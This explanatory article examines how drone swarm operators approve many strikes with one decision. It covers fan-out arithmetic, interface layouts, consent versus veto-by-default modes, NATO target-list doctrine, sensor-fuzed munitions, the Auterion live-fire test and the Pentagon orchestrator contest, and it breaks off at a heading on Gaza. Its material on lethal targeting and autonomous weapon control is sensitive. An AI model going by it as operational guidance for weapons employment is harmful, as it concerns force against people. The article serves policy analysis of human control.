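# Approving many drone swarm strikes with a single decision

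## What does a person decide when approving a swarm's strikes as one batch?

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that divide a task among themselves while one person or a small team directs the group. In *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) define swarms as multi-robot systems whose members coordinate their actions towards a common goal. Some drone light shows are not swarms, however many drones they use, because each drone follows a preprogrammed path without responding to its neighbours.

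An armed swarm can find several targets almost at once and propose to strike all of them. An engagement, or strike, is the use of force against one target by one or more drones. A batch is a set of proposed engagements that the software presents to a human for a single decision, and batch approval is the decision that allows them all to go ahead. The law of armed conflict has its own unit, the attack, which may not match an engagement or a batch. The operator may approve by pressing a button or, in some arrangements, by doing nothing until a countdown ends.

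### From one pilot per drone to one operator per group

Even the smallest drone can take up to six people to control and maintain unless it flies a pre-programmed path, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. US civil rules forbid one person to fly more than one small drone at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations. Armed forces want one person to control many drones instead. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) carries a US announcement of a programme to do this.

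The operator's attention is the limiting factor. In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) describe a swarm they built at Northrop Grumman for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and use two measures of the problem from earlier research. The first is command complexity, the number of decisions and actions a task requires of the operator. When robots work independently, the operator's effort grows in proportion to their number n, written O(n). When robots must cooperate closely, effort can grow faster because the operator keeps switching between them, as when two vehicles push the corners of one box. Effort approaches a constant, O(1), only if a single command sets many robots to work and automation handles the rest.

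The second measure, fan-out, estimates how many similar robots one person can manage:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to deal with it. Suppose a drone can manage alone for five minutes and each interaction takes thirty seconds. Fan-out is then (300 + 30) / 30, or 11 drones. These inputs are invented, but the result is within the range of eight to twelve robots that Taranta and colleagues cite from earlier experiments. With 150 drones and the same neglect time, the operator would have about two seconds for each interaction.

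Group commands get around this by spreading one interaction over many machines. If one thirty-second decision serves ten drones, the interaction time per drone falls to three seconds and fan-out rises to 101. All of the improvement comes from counting thirty seconds of the operator's attention as three seconds for each drone. That seems harmless when the command is to search a street, but much less so when it is to strike ten objects.

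Automation has greatly increased the number of vehicles one person can steer. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, cites a 2007 study which predicted that one person could reliably control no more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomy, and puts today's figure at 100. The Northrop Grumman team reports one user controlling 174 air and ground vehicles in 2021. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) describes a parallel system for one operator and up to 250 vehicles, of which the team fielded 183. The single user in the Northrop Grumman system worked beside a commander, an engineer who monitored the condition of the machines, an operations officer and field staff. All these figures count vehicles under one person's direction and don't measure how many decisions to use force a person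 can make well.

The number of drones in a swarm doesn't determine how many decisions about force its strikes involve. Fifty drones sent against one bridge need one approval, while twelve drones that find ten vehicles raise ten questions about the use of force, however well they fly themselves. Better autopilots reduce the work of flying the drones, but they leave the work of judging strikes unchanged or add to it, since a swarm that searches faster also generates more proposed strikes.

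Ekelhof and Persi Paoli argue that as a swarm grows, human control can stay effective only if it shifts towards the swarm as a whole. In *The Question of Swarms Control*, Verbruggen (2019) describes how operators can do this by switching between pre-programmed behaviours, changing settings such as the distance between drones, steering one drone to which the others respond, or placing virtual markers that attract or repel the group. She expects the first method, choosing from a "playbook" of tactics, to be the most common on the battlefield. Much of this control is indirect, because a command changes what individual drones do and the group's behaviour follows from how they react to one another. Operators also struggle to know what state the swarm is in. *GURU* states the design aim as moving the human from continuous piloting to mission intent, constraints, exceptions and authorization. Batch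 approval is a form of authorization.

### Ten proposed strikes, step by step

In a hypothetical case, twelve armed drones search farmland where an enemy armoured unit is moving. They propose ten strikes, nine on armoured vehicles in open ground and one on a truck beside a farmhouse.

First, cameras and heat sensors detect objects against the background. Software then compares each object with a target profile, a stored description such as a vehicle's shape or heat signature, and scores the resemblance. Suppose the nine armoured vehicles score 0.95 each, the truck scores 0.70 against a profile for military trucks, and the system proposes a strike on anything above 0.65. The scores measure only resemblance to a profile, so they can't show who is in the farmhouse or whether a farmer bought the truck at an army surplus sale.

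Next the swarm assigns drones to targets. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a division of labour in which a human decides what to attack and authorizes the swarm as a whole, and the swarm selects the drone to carry out the attack based on factors such as proximity and payload. A lead drone can make the assignment, or the drones can decide together by vote or auction. Here each target gets one drone, and two drones stay in reserve. If a vehicle drives off or a drone fails, the swarm recalculates the assignments, which engineers call replanning.

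The operator first becomes involved when the interface presents the set. The operator gives one answer, and the drones execute it. Objects move between the answer and the impacts, so execution also requires individuation, which means confirming that the object a drone is about to hit is the same one that someone assessed.

By the time the ten strikes reach the screen, other people have already decided much of what the swarm will target. An engineer wrote the profiles, and somebody chose the search area and the threshold of 0.65. Earlier choices have long narrowed military decisions. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give the example of a targeting specialist who limits the commander's later options by nominating one target and passing over others. A swarm does the same narrowing in seconds. The operator sees only the ten objects above the threshold, so approving or rejecting the batch cannot correct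 a profile that fits the wrong trucks.

The decision also depends on which answers the interface allows. In DARPA's CODE programme, an earlier project on cooperating drones, the human supervisor could approve a recommended action, disapprove it, or direct the group to collect more data. The third answer suits the truck best, but an interface with only "accept" and "reject" does not offer it. Other designs also offer an alternative to accepting or rejecting. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) proposes software that ranks incoming drones for interception and lets operators approve or modify the ranking. Under the scheme in *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (2025), a drone that detects an ambiguous object delays its action and presents the relevant information to a human. Applied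 to the farmland, this scheme would remove the truck from the batch and send the other nine forward, but only if the software registered the truck as ambiguous.

### The same batch on three screens

An interface could show the ten strikes as ten separate prompts. Each would fill the screen with one object, its score, the assigned drone and the surroundings, and would require its own answer. The operator would see the truck and the farmhouse together. This layout allows per-target scrutiny, in which a human examines the evidence for and against striking one particular target. At thirty seconds per prompt, the ten decisions would take five minutes, and the armoured vehicles may leave in that time.

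A list shows all ten strikes on one page, with a small picture and a score in each row and a single approval button at the bottom. The truck is still on the list, but it comes last if the software sorts by score, and the farmhouse may not fit inside the picture. The operator can open any row for more detail, but the layout doesn't require it.

The third screen shows a map with a shaded area, the figure "10" and perhaps an average match of 0.925. It no longer shows the truck separately, and the average, though correct, is so close to 0.95 that nobody would suspect one target differs from the rest. Yet approval on any of these screens can release the same ten strikes.

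Interface researchers have good reasons to use summaries. *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) lists displays that show individual robots, subgroups, areas, heat maps or summary figures, and notes that such techniques can reduce the load on the operator. In the paper's study, 31 participants used a tablet to guide 20 simulated robots past hazards to a target. The designers did not let participants select single robots directly, because tapping on one is difficult when several are close together. An operator who wanted to remove one truck from a crowded map would face the same difficulty.

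Their measure of success is less suited to strikes. Participants brought at least one robot closer to the target in 98% of tasks, and the researchers treated the robots as expendable. That standard is sensible for that task, but in a batch of strikes, nine correct strikes do not make up for a tenth that hits the wrong truck. An interface that performs well on average across a group may therefore be a poor one for approving force.

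More recent work looks for ways to keep both levels in view. *FleetScape* (2026) presents a mixed-reality table that shows layers of mission, safety and environmental data above a model of the site. The operator can switch between supervising the fleet and taking manual control. Six experienced drone pilots tried it with fleets of up to 15 drones in a simulated building inspection. The paper reports that the layers supported the pilots' situational awareness, but such a small study of building inspection is limited evidence about combat. *HECTOR* (2026) finds that many existing approaches to supervising robotic fleets give operators limited means of checking a plan while it runs, and often confine them to static displays. The fallback is to steer robots by hand, which scales badly, as the fan-out formula shows.

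### A list, a class or a goal

The approval screens differ in how much they show. Separately, a single click can mean approving any of three different things.

A batch approval can refer to a list of specific objects, such as nine vehicles and a truck at given positions. Each object the person accepts then appears to be a preselected target, meaning a specific person or object that a human has chosen before the weapon engages it. The Straits Times describes a Ukrainian system that works roughly this way. Its drones circle an area until they receive instructions to strike targets the operator has identified.

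The person can instead approve strikes on a class of objects within an area, such as any armoured vehicle inside a given square until six o'clock. They can do this before anyone has detected a vehicle there. Military planners already use areas this way for other purposes. When the US Air Force began testing a swarm of small Perdix drones, planners asked for a flight plan for each one, but had to learn to ask for a "box" of airspace because the drones worked out their own paths. For an armed swarm, the box also limits where it may strike. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports on a Swedish drone that chose its target with the help of a map drawn by humans.

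A person can also approve a mission goal, such as stopping a unit from reaching a bridge. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) gives an example of such an order, in which a commander sends an uncrewed ground vehicle to evacuate a wounded soldier. The commander ranks concealment above speed and tells the vehicle to report back if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits or if a detour adds more than 5% to the travel time. The vehicle decides how to travel within those bounds. A similar order to an armed swarm would not specify which targets to strike, or even which kinds of target. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli thought it unreasonable in 2020 to expect robots to carry out a command like "take that hill", and Verbruggen doubted that machines would grasp an operator's intent in the foreseeable future. Both judgements predate today's language models, so they are weak evidence of what software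 can now interpret. But even a swarm that understood the goal perfectly would still choose the targets, so the problem of delegation would remain.

The truck shows that the list is not always the safest of the three. An operator who accepts the list unread approves a strike on the truck, beside a farmhouse. An operator who approves "armoured vehicles in this square" excludes the truck without having seen it, as long as the matching works. If the class is widened to "military vehicles", the truck is included, and still nobody has looked at it. If the approved goal is to stop the unit, a truck that might carry fuel could rank above any of the tanks. The list's one clear advantage is that the evidence about each object exists when the person decides, though the person may not use it.

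### What silence means

Each of the three can operate under two arrangements. Management by consent requires a human to accept before the swarm strikes anything, while management by exception lets strikes proceed unless a human vetoes them in time. The second arrangement dates back to at least 2008, when *Cooperative interface of a swarm of UAVs* listed "auto with veto" among the operating modes for an uncrewed vehicle, between full manual control and an automatic mode that allows no intervention, with landing as its example.

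| What the yes refers to | Management by consent | Management by exception | The truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of specific objects | The ten strikes wait until the operator accepts the list | The ten strikes proceed when the countdown ends, unless the operator vetoes them | Has its own entry, read or unread |
| A class of objects in an area | The swarm may strike matching objects once the operator accepts the class and the area | The proposed class and area take effect unless the operator vetoes them | Outside "armoured vehicles", inside "military vehicles" |
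| A mission goal | The swarm starts choosing targets once the operator accepts the goal | The swarm starts on a goal or plan that it has proposed, unless the operator vetoes it | Depends on how the swarm weighs its value |

Approval by consent and approval by exception differ in what happens when the operator doesn't answer. She may be silent because she agrees, because she is still reading the list, or because the message never reached her. In all three cases, the strikes go ahead under exception but not under consent. If an operator working under exception has sixty seconds to review ten strikes, she has an average of six seconds for each, and if she spends the full minute on the first nine, she approves the tenth without reviewing it. If she does object in time, the interface may only let her veto the whole batch, or it may allow a partial veto, which stops some strikes and lets the others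 proceed.

Unreliable communications make an operator's silence even harder to interpret. Verbruggen reports that swarms have limited bandwidth and long delays, and that operators cannot count on reliable contact with every drone. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on human-swarm teams in civil emergencies, urges designers to ask whether operators can stop a task assignment at all times and what the swarm keeps doing when the link drops. Under management by exception, where strikes go ahead unless the operator objects, a jammed link can act as approval unless the designers make loss of contact cancel the strikes. Management by consent is safer because strikes need the operator's approval, but this protection ends once the operator approves. Chip.pl's *Trzy cele zwalczone jednocześnie po raz pierwszy w historii* (2026), a Polish report on a US live-fire test in which one soldier supervised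 three drones against three targets, says that each drone running the software continues its task even after losing all contact with the operator. With such a design, the operator cannot withdraw consent once the link fails.

Consent does not guarantee that anyone has thought about the strikes. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which argued that an operator who only reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes exercises little judgement, if any. The description is hard to dispute, although it served the US case against "control" as the right standard.

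A system can mix the two arrangements. The 2008 paper assigns an operating mode to each task and each stage of a decision separately, so a swarm might detect and assign targets without asking anyone, require consent for one step and allow only a veto at another. An operator could consent to "military vehicles in this square" at noon and then have thirty seconds to veto each vehicle the drones find. If the truck appears beside the farmhouse at four o'clock and the operator doesn't veto it because they are looking at another screen, the strike goes ahead.

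## Where does one approval already lead to many strikes?

Long before anyone built a drone swarm, commanders approved many strikes at once by signing target lists, and pilots and gunners released munitions that select vehicles automatically. The swarms now on test ranges and in Ukraine share features with both practices. The practices differ mainly in whether and when anyone examined the individual targets.

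### The commander's list

A military headquarters can put all the strikes it plans for a given period on one list, which one officer approves. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) describes how a target gets onto that list. The full procedure, deliberate targeting, is for targets that planners already know about and can schedule. A shorter one, dynamic targeting, is for targets found too late for the full procedure.

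Suppose the truck beside the farmhouse has stood there for three weeks, and an analyst suspects that it carries fuel for the armoured unit. The analyst first records what the truck is, where it stands, what it does, why it matters and what it looks like. The truck goes onto the candidate target list, which holds objects that analysts are still working on and nobody has validated. NATO requires a separate electronic folder for every target, so all the intelligence about the truck goes into its own folder. Intelligence staff then check whether that material is accurate.

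Validation comes next. The commander of the joint task force, or a delegate, chairs a board with operations, intelligence and legal staff. The board decides whether the truck is a lawful target and whether striking it would serve the commander's objectives. If so, the truck moves to the joint target list, or to a restricted list if there are limits on when or how to strike it. Protected objects go on a no-strike list, which should include the farmhouse if someone has catalogued it.

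A subordinate command, such as the air component, can now nominate the truck for attack. Specialists work out which weapon would suit it and estimate the harm to anyone in the farmhouse. The staff merge the nominations from all the components and rank them in a draft of the Joint Prioritized Target List. The commander approves the draft or delegates approval to a coordination board. NATO defines the approved list as a formal order to engage the targets on it. The list covers a set period, for example one cycle of orders to the air force. In a reservation attached to the doctrine, the United States describes a similar process for its own forces, in which air operations staff draft the list, the joint force commander approves it, and the air staff build their attack plan from it.

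The commander approves the targets as a batch and may read only a row of text about the truck. But by then, other people have compiled a file on the truck, checked the evidence, reviewed its legal status and estimated the civilian harm. NATO also tells the commander to weigh that harm against the advantage of engaging "each target". The decision on the whole list mostly sets priorities and assigns targets to forces.

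The checks also continue after approval. Before anyone strikes, the force must positively identify the target. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a legal study of how such weapons choose what to hit, treats this step as the one that singles out the particular object, which must be the one the board validated. Under the doctrine, forces should also cancel or suspend an engagement if the target turns out not to be military or if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. A pilot who sees a family loading furniture onto the truck can therefore call off that strike while the others on the list go ahead.

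Sari concludes that staff in this system select targets by repeatedly narrowing a pool of candidates, using political, military, intelligence and legal criteria, rather than through a single choice. A general signs a target list after other people have worked through each entry, whereas a swarm operator may click seconds after a camera has scored a truck at 0.70. The fact that generals have always signed lists is therefore a misleading defense of the operator's click.

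The comparison makes the list look somewhat better than it should, because doctrine describes how a staff ought to work and doesn't show how carefully any staff does. Doctrine also lets commanders decide how far to develop files on enemy military units, so the nine armoured vehicles could reach the list with thinner files than the truck. And a moving armoured unit would normally fall under dynamic targeting, which leaves much less time for the same checks. According to American doctrine, which Sari quotes, such targets "might not be characterized to the same level of detail".

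Dynamic targeting, where NATO does approve categories of targets in advance, is the fairer comparison for the farmland batch. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, approves broad sets of targets, and the joint commander specifies what counts as a time-sensitive target. Even when a sensor finds something that fits, staff still have to locate it, track it and check it against the restrictions, and the strike needs final approval before the weapon engages.

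Software increasingly does the early work of targeting. Israel's Habsora system, for example, reportedly suggests targets by cross-referencing intelligence. Sari distinguishes such decision-support tools from autonomous weapons because at least one layer of human decision stands between the tool's output and the use of force. In a swarm with batch approval, that layer could be a single person at a screen who approves the whole batch by pressing one button.

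### One release, many warheads

With some munitions, a human approves the strike before any person or machine has picked out individual vehicles. Sensor-fuzed munitions are bombs or shells that scatter smaller warheads, each with a sensor to detect vehicles below. The American CBU-97 bomb holds ten canisters of four warheads, so one release puts forty warheads over the target area. Each canister descends by parachute until a small rocket lifts and spins it, flinging the warheads outward. Each warhead scans the ground with an infrared sensor and fires a metal slug at anything that registers as a vehicle. A warhead that detects nothing is supposed to destroy itself. Two European artillery shells, BONUS and SMArt 155, work on the same principle and carry two warheads each.

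The aircrew may have seen a column on a road, while the gunners may have seen only coordinates. They make one decision, to release the weapon over that place at that moment. The warheads then select which vehicles to hit, and several may select the same one. Nobody can call off any of the strikes after release, because the warheads have no communication link. If the crew dropped such a bomb on the farmland, the warm engine of a truck or tractor could set off a warhead much as a tank would. The farmhouse is protected only if the crew drops the bomb somewhere else.

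Governments have accepted some of these weapons partly because each submunition is designed to attack only one object. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans most cluster weapons but exempts a munition with fewer than ten submunitions if each is designed to detect and engage a single target object and meets further conditions on weight and self-destruction. The European shells qualify for the exemption, but the American bomb doesn't because it carries ten canisters. The United States never joined the treaty. The exemption doesn't require anyone to look at the target object before it is attacked.

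Brimstone, a British missile designed to attack columns of armoured vehicles, can be used under two quite different kinds of approval. Aircraft can fire it in salvos. In its original mode, each missile has a radar seeker that compares the objects it detects with stored signatures of armoured vehicles. The crew sets the area in which the missiles may search, and a missile that finds no match destroys itself. In September 2011, British Tornado jets fired about two dozen Brimstones at a group of Libyan government armoured vehicles near Sebha, and the British defence ministry reported seven or eight vehicles destroyed or badly damaged. In a radar-guided salvo of that kind, the crew can see the group and approve an attack on it, but they don't decide which missile hits which vehicle. Once the missiles are searching, the crew has no practical way to spare one vehicle and hit the rest.

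A later version added laser guidance, which the Royal Air Force wanted for Afghanistan, where troops and civilians were often close together. Someone keeps a laser spot on one chosen vehicle, and the missile flies to the spot. That person sees the vehicle until impact and can usually move the spot away if a civilian appears. The crew's choice of mode therefore determines whether the missile carries out a decision about a category of target or about one particular object.

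Guns that defend ships take category approval further. The American Phalanx has been in service since 1980 and, as Sari describes it, searches, tracks, evaluates the threat and fires without any input from the operator during the engagement. When the crew switches it on, they approve fire at any incoming object that fits its settings, and it may fire many times before they switch it off. Few people object to this because forces have used such guns mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places where civilians are mostly absent. Category approval is harder to rely on in farmland with a house on it, where civilians may be present.

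### Three targets in Florida

Auterion (2026), which sells the drone software used in the test, announced in January that one operator had commanded three strike drones at Camp Blanding, a military range in Florida, and that the drones had destroyed three separate targets at the same time. The company says each drone carried a warhead built to pierce heavy armour. It also says the operator assigned objectives and authorized lethal force, while the software handled navigation, formation flying, keeping the drones apart and the final approach. Auterion calls this the first time a company has shown one person making several lethal strikes at once with small, expendable drones in a live-fire test.

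The announcement leaves open whether the operator authorized the three strikes with one action or three. It describes no approval screen and no way to abort an individual strike after authorization. One discouraging sign for aborting a strike is the Polish report that drones running this software continue their task after losing all contact with the operator.

Much of the trade coverage repeats Auterion's press release. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026) relies mainly on it, as does Army Recognition's *Auterion Conducts First U.S. Kinetic Drone Swarm Strike Controlled by Single Operator* (2026), which adds that an operator can authorize a swarm to attack several objectives at once. This is the closest any account of the test comes to describing batch approval, but it is an analyst's reading of the release, and the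 article quotes no one at the range to support it. Both outlets date the test to 13 January, which is the date at the top of the release, but the release does not say when the test took place.

Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) contains the most independent information. It describes a Pentagon video of an experiment on 8 January that appears to be the same event. A "brain" drone led three others, which struck three simulated tanks within seconds. The video's narrator said the leader drone would identify what to hit and the three followers would then attack, but Auterion told Breaking Defense that one human operator designated the targets and left the details to the software.

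The two statements differ on what the operator approved. If Auterion is right, the operator approved three particular objects, much as a commander might approve a very short target list. If the narrator is right, the operator approved a kind of target, or perhaps a mission, and the lead drone chose the objects. Both could be true if the operator marked three tanks on a map and the lead drone then had to find them again. Auterion knows its own software better than a narrator does, but it has a reason to stress the human's part, and a video of less than a minute and a half leaves little room for precision. I lean towards the company's version, but I don't consider the matter settled.

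Even a full record of the test would be little evidence of how the system handles mixed targets. The targets were three mock tanks on a range, not ambiguous objects such as a truck beside a farmhouse, and none of the accounts mentions any object that the drones had to leave alone. The small number of targets also matters, because one person can look properly at three objects in a minute or so. Inside Unmanned Systems, citing the defence publisher Janes, reports that the same software has controlled a swarm of 20 drones at a US Army exercise in Hawaii, and that Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says it can scale to "hundreds". In Munich in December 2025, the company ran ten aircraft from three manufacturers as one swarm. Meier's stated aim is that "decision-to-impact happens faster than the enemy can react", but an operator who notices a mistake after approving has to react within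 that same interval.

### Ukrainian crews and their software

Two Ukrainian companies, Swarmer and Sine Engineering, sell software that lets a small crew use several drones together. Press reports in 2025 described Swarmer's system in regular combat use, typically with three drones, one for reconnaissance and two carrying bombs. The crew chooses the target, and the drones coordinate among themselves when to drop each bomb. Swarmer says a human still decides whether to use force.

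An attack by both bombers on the same trench is one engagement. It becomes a batch when the crew sends the drones against several positions at once, or against an area in which the drones find the positions. The reports give much more detail on how many soldiers the system saves than on which of these attacks the crews carry out, or whether they can hold back one drone after approval.

Sine Engineering makes radio equipment that lets drones navigate without satellite signals, and a control system called Pasika. According to the company, drones fly to a waiting area by themselves and one pilot then directs them in turn. If so, Pasika lets one pilot make more strikes while still deciding on each one separately. The pilot can leave the truck alone by not sending a drone to it. This is slower than approving all the strikes together, because the tenth target has to wait for the first nine.

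### Orders in plain English

The Pentagon wants to go well beyond three drones. In January 2026 its technology office, the Defense Innovation Unit, announced a contest worth up to $100 million (*DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). The contest is for "orchestrator" software, which turns a commander's spoken or written orders into instructions for a fleet of uncrewed vehicles from any manufacturer. The Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over from an earlier programme to buy thousands of drones, are partners in the contest. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) explains that the Pentagon wants this software because American commanders can't spare a soldier for every drone, as Ukrainian units do.

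One of the sample orders that Breaking Defense quotes from the guidance to companies tells the vehicles to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". This order only tells them to wait, but an order to strike could take the same form. It would then approve strikes on a whole category of objects, namely anything the software classifies as a threat that is across a given line at any time until the order lapses. The operator would have seen none of these objects when giving the order.

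According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, the later phases of the contest extend to finding and engaging targets. OpenAI, which takes part through a partner company, limits its contribution to functions such as voice control and excludes target selection. Defence officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should translate commands and not control the drones' behaviour. But translation alone can change which targets are included. If an operator says "armoured vehicles" and the software passes on "military vehicles", an unarmoured military truck is now in the batch. A safe design would show the operator the translated order, and preferably the objects it currently covers, before any drone acts on it.

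The Defense Innovation Unit does not say how operators will approve strikes. Its announcement quotes Frank Donovan, the general in charge of the warfare group, as saying that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. The guidance to companies also requires a realistic display of whether the operator can still reach the vehicles, to prevent "false assumptions of control". Both requirements are sensible, but an operator can understand that ten strikes are about to happen without having examined each one.

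By November 2026 the entries had gone through live tests, and ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators considered whether each one reduced the operator's workload. The Pentagon plans to publish results when the contest ends. Workload is reasonable to measure, but one button for ten strikes would score better on it than ten separate prompts. Unless the evaluators also count the wrong targets that operators catch, the contest could favour batch approval without anyone having decided that it is acceptable.

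A new Pentagon office now holds most of the responsibility for such choices. Military Times' *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026) reports that it oversees small drones and the swarming software that guides them, and can stop a system from reaching the field. Meanwhile, outside checks have weakened. The Pentagon's independent testing office has lost 96 of its 126 civilian posts, and government auditors found that it monitors only about 15 of some 110 active programmes on one fast-track route for buying weapons.

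None of these accounts, from Florida, Ukraine or the Pentagon, describes an interface that lets an operator accept or veto a whole set of strikes with one decision, though Auterion's test may have used one. The table therefore records only what the public descriptions support and notes where they give no further detail.

| Case | Did a person examine each target before the joint decision? | Did the human approve objects or a category? |
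|---|---|---|
| NATO's prioritized target list | Yes, under the doctrine, with a folder for each target | Objects |
| Sensor-fuzed munitions | Not required; the crew may know only the area | A category: vehicles under the warheads |
| Brimstone salvo, radar mode | Not necessarily; the crew may see only the group | A category: matching vehicles in a search area |
| Brimstone, laser mode | Yes, but there is no joint decision, as someone marks each target | Objects |
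| Phalanx | No, the targets appear after activation | A category: incoming threats |
| Florida test, as Auterion describes it | Probably, since the operator designated the targets | Objects |
| Florida test, as the Pentagon's narrator describes it | Unclear, since the lead drone identified the targets | Probably a category |
| Swarmer | Yes for a single chosen target; unclear for several | Objects, or a category if the crew assigns an area |
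| Sine Engineering's Pasika | Apparently, but one at a time, with no joint decision | Objects |
| Pentagon orchestrator | Not public | Either, depending on the order |

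## Does bundling reduce the scrutiny each target receives?

Unlike a general with a target list, a swarm operator has no staff to vet each target in advance, so the operator has to do any scrutiny of individual targets at the screen before the deadline. The worry about batch approval is a testable claim that, given the same targets and evidence, an operator who approves or rejects a whole set at once will examine fewer targets, or examine each more briefly, than one who must decide on each target separately.

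There are two reasons to expect this. With one decision for n targets, the operator doesn't have to open any single item, because the approval button works whether or not she has looked. The deadline may also apply to the batch as a whole. If she has T seconds to decide and needs o seconds to grasp the whole set, the average time available for each target is

(T − o) / n

Suppose the swarm allows 90 seconds for the ten strikes in the farmland, and the operator needs 15 of them to take in the map. That leaves (90 − 15) / 10, or 7.5 seconds per target. With twenty targets, it leaves 3.75 seconds each, and probably less, since a larger set takes longer to grasp.

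These figures are averages, and the operator can spread the time unevenly. If she looks at each of the nine armoured vehicles for two seconds, she has 57 seconds left for the truck.

Ten separate prompts within the same 90 seconds would allow nine seconds each, minus the time it takes to switch between them. If switching takes more than a second and a half, separate prompts leave less time per target than the batch does. With a fixed deadline, then, most of the time pressure comes from the number of targets, though bundling also lets the operator skip some of them. Time pressure and bundling tend to occur together because designers bundle strikes to meet deadlines that separate prompts would miss.

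The deadline can also be too short for any scrutiny. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, reviews air defence systems, drones that circle before diving on a target, and software that supports targeting decisions. She finds that humans still authorize attacks but have less control because of the speed involved and the number of linked systems they must watch. Air defence operators often have only a couple of seconds to decide. If T is two seconds and o is fifteen, the formula gives a negative number, meaning the decision is due before the operator understands what they are approving.

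In September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, raised the same concern before a US congressional human rights commission. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She questioned whether a person who supervises several systems can recognize a wrong recommendation and step in before it does harm.

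### Operators who accept a whole plan

A direct test would give two groups of operators the same ten proposed strikes, one of them wrong. One group would approve or reject all ten with a single decision, while the other would decide on each strike separately. The experimenter would count how often each group caught the wrong strike and how often it rejected a correct one. The experiment would run once with equal total time and once with equal time per target, to separate the effect of bundling from that of the deadline.

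Experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied a similar setting, but none compared approving strikes together with approving them one at a time. Each put one person in charge of several uncrewed vehicles in a simulated mission to find, track and destroy targets. Software drew up a schedule for the whole group, and the operator could accept it, reject it or try to change it. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested three rates of replanning. The faster rates could increase operators' workload and worsen the system's overall performance. Operators who ignored the software's prompts to consider a new plan also did worse.

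Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, then let 29 people choose how often they were prompted to judge a plan. Each person went through three 15-minute sessions, which began with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Prompts every 30 seconds meant up to thirty plans to judge in a session, compared with about seven at 120 seconds. Participants could turn a dial to set any interval up to six minutes or switch the prompts off.

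Participants used the dial that set the pace of the prompts in 62% of the trials, but the median setting at the end of a session was the same as at the start, at 30 seconds in sessions that began at 30 and 45 seconds in those that began at 45. Sessions that began with faster prompts also ended with lower system performance. People evidently don't reliably correct a bad pace, even when they can. Whoever sets the default deadline for a batch therefore strongly influences how much scrutiny the targets get.

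Maere, Clare and Cummings, in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that more replanning led the system to destroy more targets but track them less well. For a batch of strikes, this would be a bad trade even though it would look like progress if measured by targets destroyed, because continuous tracking is one of the main ways to make sure that a drone hits the vehicle someone assessed.

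In all these studies, a plan was a list of tasks such as searching an area or following a target. The researchers bundled the scheduling but not the use of force, so the operator still had to identify the targets and approve each weapon launch. The results are therefore evidence about how people handle machine-made plans under time pressure, but not about what happens when approving a plan also approves the weapon launches.

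Another experiment from the same laboratory comes a little closer to measuring attention to single targets. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues gave thirty people four vehicles, one of them armed, and hid ten targets in the area. The screen for comparing schedules showed each as a geometric figure, with a grid for the area the vehicles would search and bars for the share of high-, medium- and low-priority tasks they would carry out. An operator could compare two schedules at a glance without looking at any of the individual targets.

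Each participant used one of three versions of the software. The first had fixed priorities, the second let the operator pick one priority, and the third allowed any combination. During the mission, operators received messages that some targets marked "unknown" were in fact friendly or hostile, and had to relabel them. People who could combine priorities relabelled targets more accurately than people with the fixed version, although all three groups found and destroyed similar numbers of targets. More involvement in the overall plan seems to have helped people keep track of individual targets, which is some evidence against the worry about bundling. But the simulated sensors never made a false detection, so no participant had to notice an error such as the software mistaking a farmer's truck for a military one.

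These findings concern planning software from around 2010 to 2012, which scored its plans on a few quantities that the designers had chosen. Better software might give operators fewer errors to catch, but it might also make them less inclined to look. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) measured what the 31 participants in their tablet study knew about the situation. They asked participants to rate their own awareness after each task, and they also paused the task, blanked the screen and asked what was going on. They did not study plan approval, but the same method could help show how closely operators check plans from better software. An experimenter could pause a batch approval just after the click and ask what the tenth target was.

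### Twenty seconds for each target in Gaza

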